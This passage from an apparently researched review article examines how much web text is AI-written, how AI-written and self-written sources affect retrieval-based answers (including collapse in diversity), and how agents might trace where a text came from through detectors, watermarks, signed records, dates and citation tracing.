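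| Graphite, reported by Axios | New articles in English | Early 2026 | About 50% |

The two figures of 35% cover different periods, so they agree less closely than they seem to. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for pages that were new in mid-2025. Pew's is an average over pages dated from late 2022 onwards, including many from 2023, when AI-written text was rarer. The share among the newest pages in Pew's sample was therefore probably above 35%, and so closer to Graphite's figure of half.

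The estimates for English pages differ more, at 10% and 32.8%, even though both teams used open Pangram on the same archive, a month apart. Most of the difference seems to come from short pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and pages whose text they could not extract, which together made up 42% of captures. If English pages were left out at the same rate and none of those left out were AI-written, 32.8% of the remaining English pages would be about 19% of all English pages.

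Pew's 10% is the uncorrected share of pages flagged. Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.99 (open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT) raises it to about 13%. About six points of the difference remain unexplained. The teams extracted the text differently and may have set different thresholds for a flag. Visokay and colleagues calculate that open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages under a definition like Pew's. Pew's 10% is below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

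Graphite's flat trend is also hard to reconcile with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found after January 2025. In the example of 1,000 pages, a steady flow raises the stock by less each year, so something else must have changed for the stock to grow faster. Shops and small businesses may have adopted AI later than publishers of articles did, site owners may have used it to rewrite old pages, or the total number of new pages may have risen. A growing rate of false alarms would produce the same pattern, and no survey has yet separated these explanations.

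All the surveys used some version of Pangram, alone or with other detectors, so they may share its mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had used unrelated tools. Pangram also gave research credits or a grant to the teams led by Visokay and Dolezal, and both teams state that the company had no say in the research.

### What AI systems cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos took 712 questions about health, politics and the environment from collections of real chatbot queries. They put them to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity through the websites that ordinary users see. The answers cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram rated 3,056 of these, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written.

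They call this a lower bound because the detector misses some AI-written text. If Pangram missed 31% of AI-written sources, as it did on the sites that journalists had identified, and wrongly flagged almost no human-written ones, the true share would be about 0.16 / 0.69, or 23%. That would still be below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages. Perhaps search engines filter out some AI-written text, but the comparison is loose because the citations cover only three subjects.

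On the same questions, the AI-written share of cited sources was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is too low because its denominator is all 10,453 sources that ChatGPT cited, including those with no readable text. If 73% of them were readable, as in the study overall, the share would be about 10%, still less than half of Copilot's.

Most of the AI-written sources came from rarely cited sites. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written sources. This fits the finding that AI-written text is most common on poorly connected sites. Blocking a few prominent sites would therefore remove few of the AI-written sources.

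In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work for Graphite, found that a far higher share of ChatGPT's references were AI-written. They classified 38.9% as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in early June, when they collected references for the same questions again. They gathered the references as starting material for simulations of AI systems that retrieve their own writing.

The choice of questions explains much of the gap. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for a comparison of products, businesses or places, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. They note that marketers target such questions, and a company that wants to appear in the answers has a reason to publish many cheap pages. In January the share was 41.1% for comparisons but only 20.6% for more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The overall figure implies that comparisons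 supplied almost nine-tenths of the references. If each type of question had supplied half, the overall figure would have been about 31%.

That still leaves 20.6% for general questions, compared with roughly 10% for ChatGPT in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit. Druck and Smith used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted any text it labelled "Mixed" as AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out sources that Pangram rated only "Possibly AI". Including those would have raised their overall share from 16% to 17.4%, so how doubtful cases were counted made little difference with Pangram. It may matter more with GPTZero, but Druck and Smith do not report how many references were mixed. The gap could also reflect the subjects, since questions about health and politics lead to many government and academic sites. Running both detectors on the same set of links would show how much of the gap comes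 from the detectors.

Graphite has a business interest in making companies worry about how they appear in AI answers, and some of its questions came from its own marketing software. The figures are useful for the kinds of questions shoppers ask, but not as a measure of everything people ask ChatGPT. The change between January and June is more trustworthy than the level, because the questions and the counting rule stayed the same. The share rose to 45.8% for comparisons and 27.5% for general questions. The overall rise was smaller than both of these rises because general questions, which had the lower share, supplied more of the references in June than in January.

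TechRadar reported that, in Graphite's earlier research, most AI-generated articles did not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. This can be true even if 40% of ChatGPT's references are AI-written. If AI produced a million articles and ChatGPT cited 1,000 of them, along with 1,500 pages by people, 99.9% of the AI-written articles would never appear in an answer, but the 1,000 that did would make up 40% of the citations.

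### AI-written does not mean false

These surveys define AI-written text broadly, so the pages they count may include a doctor's article polished by a model and a council notice an official drafted with a chatbot, as well as invented news. Allaham and Diakopoulos found flagged sources on earth.gov and in the US government's archive of medical papers, but could not tell whether the sources were good or bad.

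Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web had become less accurate as AI-written text spread. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid fact-checkers looked for evidence on them. The share of refuted claims in each month's sample had a correlation of −0.19 with that month's level of AI-written text. This suggests slightly fewer errors in months with more AI-written text, but a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance.

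The result counts against a dramatic rise in falsehoods, but it can't rule out a modest one. With about 33 monthly samples, the test could distinguish only a correlation of roughly a third or more from chance. It also compared months, so it did not show whether the AI-written pages in a given month had more errors than the human-written ones. And a claim counted as an error only if a fact-checker found reliable evidence against it. A false statement that the Aldermere pool had closed because of budget cuts might well have received the verdict "not enough evidence", which did not count as an error. The test was therefore least able to catch mistakes about local and obscure facts, for which agents most need the pages they retrieve.

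The same study did find a loss of diversity. It measured how similar pages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same and values near 0 mean unrelated. Average similarity was about a third higher between AI-written pages (0.070) than between the others (0.053). Both values are low because randomly chosen pages are mostly about different things. An agent usually retrieves several pages about one topic, and this measure does not show whether those pages repeat one another. AI-written pages were also much more positive in tone, but the study found no significant decline in the variety of writing styles.

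## What AI-written sources do to answers: laboratory simulations

Simulations can test how AI-written text affects agents' answers by changing only the sources. Surveys can estimate how much of this text agents encounter, but not its effect. In some simulations, researchers add AI-written pages to a small collection and record what a system retrieves, cites and answers. In others, the system's own answers become pages that it later retrieves.

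### Adding AI-written pages one at a time

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a set of real search questions with human-checked answers. For each question, they downloaded ten pages from Google's results and had GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model, write 20 articles, each combining a random selection of those pages. They added one article per round for 20 rounds, so each question ended up with 30 pages, two-thirds of them AI-written.

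In every round a ranker chose ten pages, and GPT-5 nano answered the question from them. The researchers tried two rankers. One was BM25, a long-established formula that scores a page by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words extra weight. The other was GPT-5 nano itself, which ordered the pages by meaning. A larger model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each answer agreed with the reference answer.

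The table gives the pool, exposure and citation shares of AI-written pages in selected rounds.

| Ranker | AI-written pages added | Pool share | Exposure share | Citation share | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 5 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 20 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
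| GPT-5 nano | 5 | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 10 | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 20 | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

By the last round, the pool had two AI-written pages for every original, and the top ten had about four for every original. The odds that a page was AI-written were therefore about twice as high in the top ten as in the pool. Each AI-written page had about a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, compared with about 20% for each original. The advantage was different in earlier rounds. With five articles added, the odds in the top ten were about one and a half times those in the pool. With ten added, they were three times as high when GPT-5 nano ranked the pages.

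The design explains part of this advantage. Yu, Kim and Kim told the model to write like a search marketer and to include distinctive words from the original pages. BM25 gives such words heavy weight. Real marketers use similar methods, so the test is a fair imitation of a content farm, but it does not show how unoptimised AI-written text ranks. The researchers also do not report checking whether people wrote the original pages. Some of those pages were probably AI-written, in which case the true AI-written share of the pool was above zero from the start.

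### Why accuracy held steady

Accuracy stayed between about 68% and 71% as AI-written pages came to dominate the results. Yu, Kim and Kim call this state "deceptively healthy" because the answers look as good as before, even though most of the evidence now comes from one model.

Much of that stability came from the experiment's design. The judge marked 67% of the AI-written pages as correct, but only 52% of the originals. This is as expected, because an article that combines several pages has several chances to include the right answer. The result shows that reasonably good summaries of the web do not make answers worse, but accuracy could still fall if the new pages were less reliable than the ones they replaced.

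If the retrieved pages were typical of their kind, the share of correct pages in the top ten rose from 52% to about 64%. Yet answer accuracy rose by less than two points with GPT-5 nano's ranking and fell slightly with BM25. A likely reason is that the articles mostly repeated the originals, so they gave the model little new information.

A separate condition used AI-written pages that contained wrong facts. The judge marked only 38% of these pages as correct. When they made up 67% of the pool, they were 19% of the pages that BM25 retrieved and less than 0.1% of those that GPT-5 nano retrieved. Answers almost never cited them. With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

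That fall is only weak evidence of harm, because chance or the order of the pages can evidently move accuracy by about two points. When GPT-5 nano ranked the pages, the top ten were almost entirely the same ten originals in every round, yet accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0%. The small gains in the main experiment may also be due to chance.

The ranking task was also easy, because each question came with ten pages that Google had ranked highly. When a question falls in a data void, like the one about Aldermere's swimming pool, there may be no good page to rank above the misleading ones.

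### Do rankers favour AI-written text?

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether rankers favour AI-written text that nobody has optimised. They had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite every document in a collection of scientific abstracts and a collection of Wikipedia passages, without showing it the questions. They then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Human judges compared 100 pairs and found the two versions equally relevant in all but one. A neutral ranker should therefore put each version first about equally often.

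BM25 favoured human-written text, ranking a relevant human-written abstract first for 26.7% of questions and a relevant AI rewrite first for 21.0%. Neural retrievers turn texts into lists of numbers and compare them by meaning. All four in the study favoured the AI rewrites, a pattern that Dai and colleagues named source bias. One of them, ANCE, ranked the human version first for 15.3% of questions and the AI version first for 24.7%.

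BM25's lean towards human text is the opposite of what Yu, Kim and Kim found. The added keywords probably explain the difference, because Llama 2 was not told to include any.

One explanation for source bias is that AI-written text is more predictable than human writing. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily guess each next word. Neural retrievers are built from language models, and *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that they therefore score predictable documents too highly. If so, source bias would be inherent in neural retrievers.

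*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) suggests that the bias comes from training instead. The researchers reproduced the original result but noticed that all four neural retrievers had been trained on MS MARCO's examples of relevant passages. They then compared versions of one retriever, Contriever, from before and after that training. The earlier version ranked the human-written abstract first for 27.7% of questions and the AI rewrite first for 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Perplexity did not explain the change. When the researchers measured it with the retriever's own internals, the more predictable passage scored higher only about half the time, which is what chance would produce.

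Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings towards AI text, but their figures are more mixed. After training, seven of eight combinations of retriever and collection favoured AI text at the top rank. In three of the eight, though, the preference for AI text was weaker than before training.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a broader test with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 comparisons. The five general-purpose models gave mixed results, and three favoured human text on most collections. When the researchers used MS MARCO to train three retrievers that had learned without labels, the number of comparisons that favoured AI text rose from 16 to 38 of 42.

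They suggest that retrievers learn a shortcut from the relevance labels they are trained on. Both AI rewrites and the passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection and slightly more specific in their vocabulary, so a retriever that learns to favor those features will also favor AI text. The features that Huang and colleagues measured can explain only a small part of this preference, because the correlation between perplexity and a passage's score was never stronger than −0.033. The preference also persisted after they made the AI versions longer, so length doesn't explain it.

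Changing a retriever's training data can weaken or strengthen its preference for AI-written text. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference by balancing the training examples, and also by removing part of the retriever's numerical representation of each text. Xion and Nejdl found that most retrievers came to favour AI text after being trained on AI-written passages. After training on human-written Wikipedia passages, Contriever ranked the human version first for 41.7% of questions and the AI version first for 14.6%. After training on AI rewrites of those passages, it ranked the human version first for 22.1% and the AI version first for 36.7%.

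These tests isolate one component of a search engine. A commercial engine can also weigh links, a site's reputation and what users click, any of which could cancel or add to the preference for AI text. The tests give good reason to expect that some search tools favour AI text, but they don't show how much a given agent's results change.

### When answers become sources

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated the feedback loop between answers and sources with five language models and 800 factual questions. The models answered, the researchers added the answers to the collection, and the models answered again using text retrieved from it. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results.

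That number is less dramatic than it sounds. The first round added five AI-written texts per question, so ten rounds at that rate would add 50, enough to fill the top 50.

Between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct text among the top five results fell by about a fifth on the two collections with reported figures, but the accuracy of the models' answers hardly changed. The retrieved texts came to agree almost without exception with the answers a model got right, while correct texts dropped out of the top results for questions it got wrong. By the later rounds, the answers to fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next.

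So although average accuracy held steady, the models' mistakes had become harder to correct. In the Aldermere example, early answers that wrongly blamed budget cuts could rank above the newspaper's report, and later agents would repeat the error with more pages to support it.

Druck and Smith studied how this kind of loop affects the variety of answers. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each simulation began with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. In every round, the model answered the question ten times from its current sources. It then expanded one or more of those answers into articles, which became sources for later rounds.

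The simulations differed in how quickly these self-written articles took over. The table shows results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat, on 101 questions that compare products, places or people and 57 broader ones.

| Design | What happens each round | Comparison questions collapsed, start and end | General questions collapsed, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all | Self-written articles replace every source | 3%, 88% | 30%, 91% |
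| Replace one | A self-written article replaces one original until none is left | 3%, 88% | 21%, 95% |
| Search | A self-written article joins the pool, and a search tool picks passages from it | 2%, 77% | 32%, 75% |

A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. A general question counted as collapsed when another model, GPT-5.2, compared ten pairs of answers and classified every pair as paraphrases. By these definitions, 79.6% of all simulations had collapsed in their final round.

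In the largest runs, the researchers stopped a simulation once every sampled pair had matched for four rounds, so a collapse counted even if it might later have reversed. The rule probably made little difference, because smaller runs of the same design without it collapsed about as often.

The question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" shows how the narrowing happens. (Twitch is a site for live video.) At first, all ten answers named Kai Cenat, half named xQc and two named Squeezie. After five rounds of replacing one source at a time, each streamer appeared either in every answer or in none. xQc was in all of them, and Ninja, a frequent choice at the start, was in none.

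Which names survive depends largely on chance. An article based on one randomly chosen answer has an 80% chance of leaving out a streamer who appears in two answers out of ten. If it does, and the article becomes a source, the next answers and the next article are less likely to name that streamer. When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different names survived each time. Across their search simulations and others, popular choices usually lasted, but even names that appeared in all ten answers at the start disappeared about 7% to 10% of the time.

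As a control, the researchers repeated the rounds without adding any self-written articles, and the answers did not collapse. Asking the same question repeatedly is therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

Replacing just one of the five to ten original articles with a self-written one raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3% to 22.8%. Replacing every source at once raised it only slightly more, to 28.7%.

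### Do models prefer their own writing?

The strong effect of one article suggests that models give their own text extra weight. In the round after the first replacement, Druck and Smith measured a citation rate of 38.9% for articles the model had written itself. Original pages had much lower rates, with little difference between those a detector classed as AI-written (9.4%) and those it classed as human-written (7.4%).

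Self-written articles also scored higher for relevance, organisation and directness. But even among sources to which GPT-5.2 gave full marks on all three, self-written articles were still cited 38.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the originals. In a statistical model that accounted for eight quality scores, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate.

This comparison cannot show whether the model cites its own articles because the writing is familiar or because the content is more useful. A self-written article expands an answer that the model had assembled from all the originals, so it may contain the whole answer, while an original page could earn full marks and still cover only part of it. In trial runs, collapse was less common when the search tool returned smaller pieces of each article. This favours the second explanation, because smaller pieces are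 less likely to contain a complete answer. Druck and Smith propose testing whether a model also cites another model's articles too often, but they have not yet done so.

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to rewrite human passages without changing the facts, then had both models rate the rewrites and the originals. When asked to rate general quality, each model rated its own rewrites above the human originals. When asked how well a passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference. Llama 2's preference for its own rewrites shrank on one set of questions but grew on the other, so the title's claim that LLMs are "not biased" in retrieval-augmented generation is too broad.

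GPT-3.5 also rated correct human passages above its own incorrect ones when it judged them as answers to a question. These models are old and the questions had short factual answers, so the results do not refute Druck and Smith, but they suggest that self-preference depends on the task and that a model can avoid it when a question has a clear factual answer.

### Lost diversity and lost accuracy

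The collapse experiments show that answers became more alike, but they do not measure accuracy, so they cannot show whether answers became worse. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because answers to those should agree anyway. For the questions they kept, nobody can say that a list with xQc is right and one with Ninja is wrong.

Some of the lost variety may not have been worth much either. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two lists can differ without reflecting different views. Someone who asks once gets one list whether or not variety has been lost. The harm appears across many users, who all hear about the same streamers, restaurants or products, while anything that dropped out by chance is unlikely to return.

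The simulations also leave out things that could restore variety. They add no new human writing, whereas on the real web people write about, for example, newly popular streamers. Every added article also comes from the same model. About 39% of the original pages cited by ChatGPT were already AI-written, yet only a few per cent of comparison questions had collapsed at the start, so a large AI-written share is not enough to cause collapse. Collapse seems to depend on how much of the AI-written text repeats the model's own answer to the same question.

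A mix of models might slow the process. Hodel (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found that a varied group of models kept its performance longer than a single dominant model. That study concerns models that train on AI-written text, so it supports the idea only by analogy. But Druck and Smith cite a simulation by Tianyu Wang and colleagues in which different models sharing one database became more alike.

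Different models may also make similar choices from the start. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models real papers on one topic and let them cite only a few. Models from several companies favoured the same papers, while the study detected no shared preference among human experts. Even the best combination of models left more than half of the excess concentration in citations. Asking a second agent may therefore add less variety than a user expects, even when people wrote all the sources.

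*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that models gave more diverse answers when they used retrieved documents than when they relied on stored knowledge alone, at least on the topics it tested. It warns that this benefit may depend on people continuing to write those documents. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones, and it argues that evaluations should measure diversity as well as accuracy. An accuracy score would miss this narrowing because each of the standard answers is correct.

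Together, the simulations are good evidence that AI-written sources can make answers more uniform, and much weaker evidence that they make the average answer less accurate. But the accuracy tests used questions that many pages, and often the model's stored knowledge, could answer. None tested a recent local fact that only one page reports. If the Aldermere newspaper is the only source that mentions corrosion, an agent that can no longer find that dissenting page won't find the right answer.

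## Can an agent tell where a text came from?

The origin of a text matters even when the text is accurate, because agreement between pages is evidence only to the extent that the pages are independent. Suppose an agent starts with even odds that corrosion closed the Aldermere pool, and that a report naming corrosion is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report triples the odds, so one report gives 3 to 1, or 75%, and five give 243 to 1, or 99.6%. If four of the five only reword the first, they would have appeared whether or not the first was right, so the odds stay at 3 to 1.

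Many sources fall between these extremes. Two reporters may interview different residents but rely on the same council spokesman. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for this. If k sources have normally distributed errors of equal size, with a correlation of ρ between them, they are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent sources. At a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth about 1.7, which in the pool example gives odds of roughly 6 to 1, or 86%. A hundred such sources are still worth slightly less than two, so an agent gains more from one page with a different origin than from dozens more like the first five.

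In circular sourcing, a claim seems to have several independent sources, but they all lead back to one, sometimes to an earlier version of the claim itself. In 2009, someone added the wrong release year, 1991, to Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch. The BBC repeated the year in a 2011 article. Primary sources confirmed several times that the watch came out in 1989, but the BBC's reputation made the error hard to remove. The correct year returned only after KSNV, a television station, covered the mistake in 2019. Until then, an agent that checked Wikipedia against the BBC would have found that they agreed, even though both dates came from the same error.

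### Do models discount copies?

Copying is routine in journalism. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the collection, so many articles' near-copies were missing from it. Most of the matches labelled genuine were news agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner.

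They then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models could not draw on stored knowledge, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
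|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (Microsoft) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, counted copies as evidence regardless of the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account but overcorrected. It rejected even true claims whenever they carried the note, although it accepted most claims backed by a single unlabelled report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as a reason to count the three reports as one. It accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, which is how a page and its AI rewrites would look to an agent.

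These models are old, but a newer one made a related mistake with medical papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a paper from a clinical trial and asked which of two other papers came from a different trial. It chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. But when they asked it, in separate sessions, to combine the first paper with a second from the same trial, it marked the second as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each claim. The model could evidently recognise the connection when asked, but did not take it into account when weighing the evidence.

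An instruction to group papers by trial cut the error from four attempts in five to none on each of two later claims. This is encouraging, but two claims are few, and the same kind of instruction can do harm. Shao and colleagues built puzzles in which two sources each issue three reports, every report is right 65% of the time, and the correct probability can be calculated exactly. They told models to count only the earliest report from each source. This rule is right when the other reports are exact copies, but it discards good evidence when the reports' errors are independent.

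In the puzzles with independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule "count each source once" almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, and its answers improved. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse with the rule when errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. An agent that follows the rule therefore still needs to find out how its sources are related.

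### Detectors applied to one page

A detector that is accurate enough for a survey can still mislead an agent about a single page. Researchers doing a survey need only a total, so they can estimate the number of false alarms and subtract it. But an agent has to judge the page it has opened, and the chance that a page flagged as AI-written really is depends on how common AI-written text is among pages of that kind.

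The table applies the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for the open version of Pangram to 1,000 pages of each kind. In their measurements, the detector caught about 73% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combine English with another language.

| Kind of page | AI-written | AI-written and flagged | Human-written and flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
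|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 295 | 215 | 32 | 87% |
| .gov | 58 | 42 | 42 | 50% |
| English and another language | 202 | 147 | 227 | 39% |

The calculation is approximate because it treats all the .com and .gov pages as English and assumes the same error rates for both, although the detector's rate of false alarms varies with the type of site. Even with equal error rates, a flag on a .gov page is less reliable than one on a .com page, because a smaller share of .gov pages is AI-written. On these figures, an agent that discarded every flagged .gov page would throw out as many human-written pages as AI-written ones.

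A better detector nearly eliminates false alarms. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages archived before 2022, and it flagged two. But an unflagged page may still be AI-written. In the test by Allaham and Diakopoulos, Pangram missed 31% of articles from known AI-written sites. At that rate, about one in nine of the .com pages it did not flag would be AI-written.

An AI detector's flag can also do harm before anyone knows whether it is right. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. Even a correct flag concerns only the wording and doesn't show whether the facts came from a reporter at a council meeting or from another website.

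### Watermarks in generated text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into its output so that software can recognise the text later. In the best-known design, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, software uses the preceding token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

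If half the vocabulary is green at each step, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, a count that ordinary text would reach by chance only about once in 100 million texts. If a paraphrase removes three-quarters of the 40 extra green tokens, 110 remain, and ordinary text reaches that count nearly one time in ten.

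Longer texts make up for some of this loss. In a later test by Kirchenbauer's group, people thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, and the detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Short news items often have fewer tokens than that.

A developer can base each division on more of the preceding text. This preserves the quality of the writing but makes the watermark easier to break, because changing any word in that text changes the lists. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes this trade-off, and newer designs try to avoid it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a signature made by steering the model's internal activity survived automatic paraphrasing better than the green-list method did. The signature worked slightly less well when the researchers also paraphrased the human-written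 texts, since a paraphrasing model can leave traces that resemble it.

Ordinary editing can weaken a watermark even when nobody is trying to hide anything, and *SAMark* (2026) points out that people routinely edit, shorten and reword AI drafts before publishing them. Watermarks also work only if the developer adds them, and anyone running a model with downloadable weights can leave them out. A watermark is therefore good evidence that a model wrote the text, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a person did.

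### Signed content records

A publisher can also attach a record of origin to its own work. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and stores it in the record, along with optional details of who made the file, when, and with what tools. The publisher then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, and if someone has altered even one character of the signed content, the fingerprint no longer matches.

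If the Aldermere newspaper signed its report, an agent could confirm that the text came from the newspaper and had not changed since. A site that reworded the report could not pass its version off as the newspaper's. But the signature would not show that the roof was corroded or that the newspaper had been truthful about its use of AI.

The standard was developed around photographs and video, which people usually share as files. When people copy text out of its file, they lose the record. Agents may lose it too, because converting a page to plain text would probably remove a record stored inside script tags. The fetcher would have to check the signature before the conversion and pass on the result.

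Until most publishers sign their pages, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a page is AI-written. Suppose 5% of human-written pages and 1% of AI-written pages are signed. Finding a signature then multiplies the odds that a page is human-written by five, while finding none lowers those odds by only 4%.

### Publication dates and archived copies

Dates can sometimes show whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Very little AI-written text was online before 2022, so a page archived in 2019 almost certainly has a human author, even if a detector flags it as AI-written. Dates can also rule out copying in one direction, since a report published on Thursday can't be based on a page written the next day.

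A page's date is weak evidence by itself because the site's owner can change it. Most pages also have no date that software can read. An archived copy is better because an outside organisation recorded when it saved the page. It proves that the text existed by then, but not when the text first appeared. An archive may save a popular copy days before it reaches the obscure original, and it can't save pages from sites that block it.

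Even with reliable dates, an agent may credit the wrong publisher. Metales and colleagues looked for the earliest article in each group of near-copies and most often found it on a news agency's own site or on the site of a client that carried the agency's story. An agent that credited the earliest page would often name a newspaper that had done none of the reporting.

The first page published about an event can also be wrong. The incorrect page about budget cuts could have appeared an hour after the Aldermere pool closed, days before the newspaper's reporter read the engineer's survey.

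### Lists of trusted sites

A developer can avoid judging each page by limiting an agent to approved sites or ranking those sites higher. Even without such rules, models favor some kinds of sources over others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models with downloadable weights on pairs of conflicting facts attributed to invented sources. Overall, the models favored government bodies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users.

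When information from a less trusted source appeared more than once, models could come to prefer it over information from a more trusted source. Additional training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The tests used multiple-choice questions about fictional facts laid out in tables, so they show a tendency in the models but don't measure how often an agent goes wrong on real pages.

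All 13 models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations. Most gave a slight advantage to a newspaper local to the story, but a weekly like Aldermere's would probably still rank below a national title that got the story second-hand. A fixed list is worse for such a newspaper, because its compiler may never have heard of Aldermere. Reputable news sites also block AI programs more often than other sites, so a list of them will include many pages the agent can't open.

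A publisher on a list of trusted sources can still get a particular claim wrong. The BBC would be on almost any such list, and it repeated the wrong year for the Casio watch. A trusted name is a good reason to open a page first, but it doesn't show where the publisher got the fact.

### Tracing a claim to its first appearance

An agent can tell where a text came from only by tracing its claims back to their sources. *SurveyGen-I* (2025) describes a system for writing scientific surveys that does this. The system scans each retrieved passage for citations, uses a model to identify which ones point to the work that introduced the idea, finds that work and gives its abstract to the writing model. This is better than relying on the second-hand account, but many claims depend on details that an abstract leaves out.

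An agent can still find useful evidence about a text when it can't reach the original. In an example from *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a GPT-5 agent was checking a reference to a court decision that was missing from CourtListener, a free database of American case law. It searched the web and found a federal court filing that quoted the decision, but Google Scholar had no copy. The agent correctly concluded that a decision missing from two databases was not necessarily invented. The check took 30 steps, far more than most users would want for every citation.

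Agents may not examine sources closely without a reason to. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether they consult underlying records when a page offers a plausible but misleading answer. With such pages present, the accuracy of one agent built on GPT-5.4 fell by 48 percentage points. *DRNOISE* attributes such failures to agents accepting an attractive direct answer instead of consistently checking the records.

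A citation can also hide where a claim came from. *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) reports a small pilot on citations that credit a work the system never retrieved and had only read about in another text. The pilot's reviewer judged that the other text had supplied the whole claim in 16 such citations and part of it in four. One answer credited a claim about courage to a book, although the system's note on the book contained no passage that supported the claim.

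Web pages often copy without citing anything, so an agent may have no citations to follow. Metales and colleagues tried to recognise such copies from their content. Software that compares runs of five words caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 AI rewrites. They therefore measured how many of the names, numbers, dates and quotations in a later article were missing from the earlier one. Independent reporting usually adds a new witness or figure, while a rewrite mostly repeats those in the earlier article.

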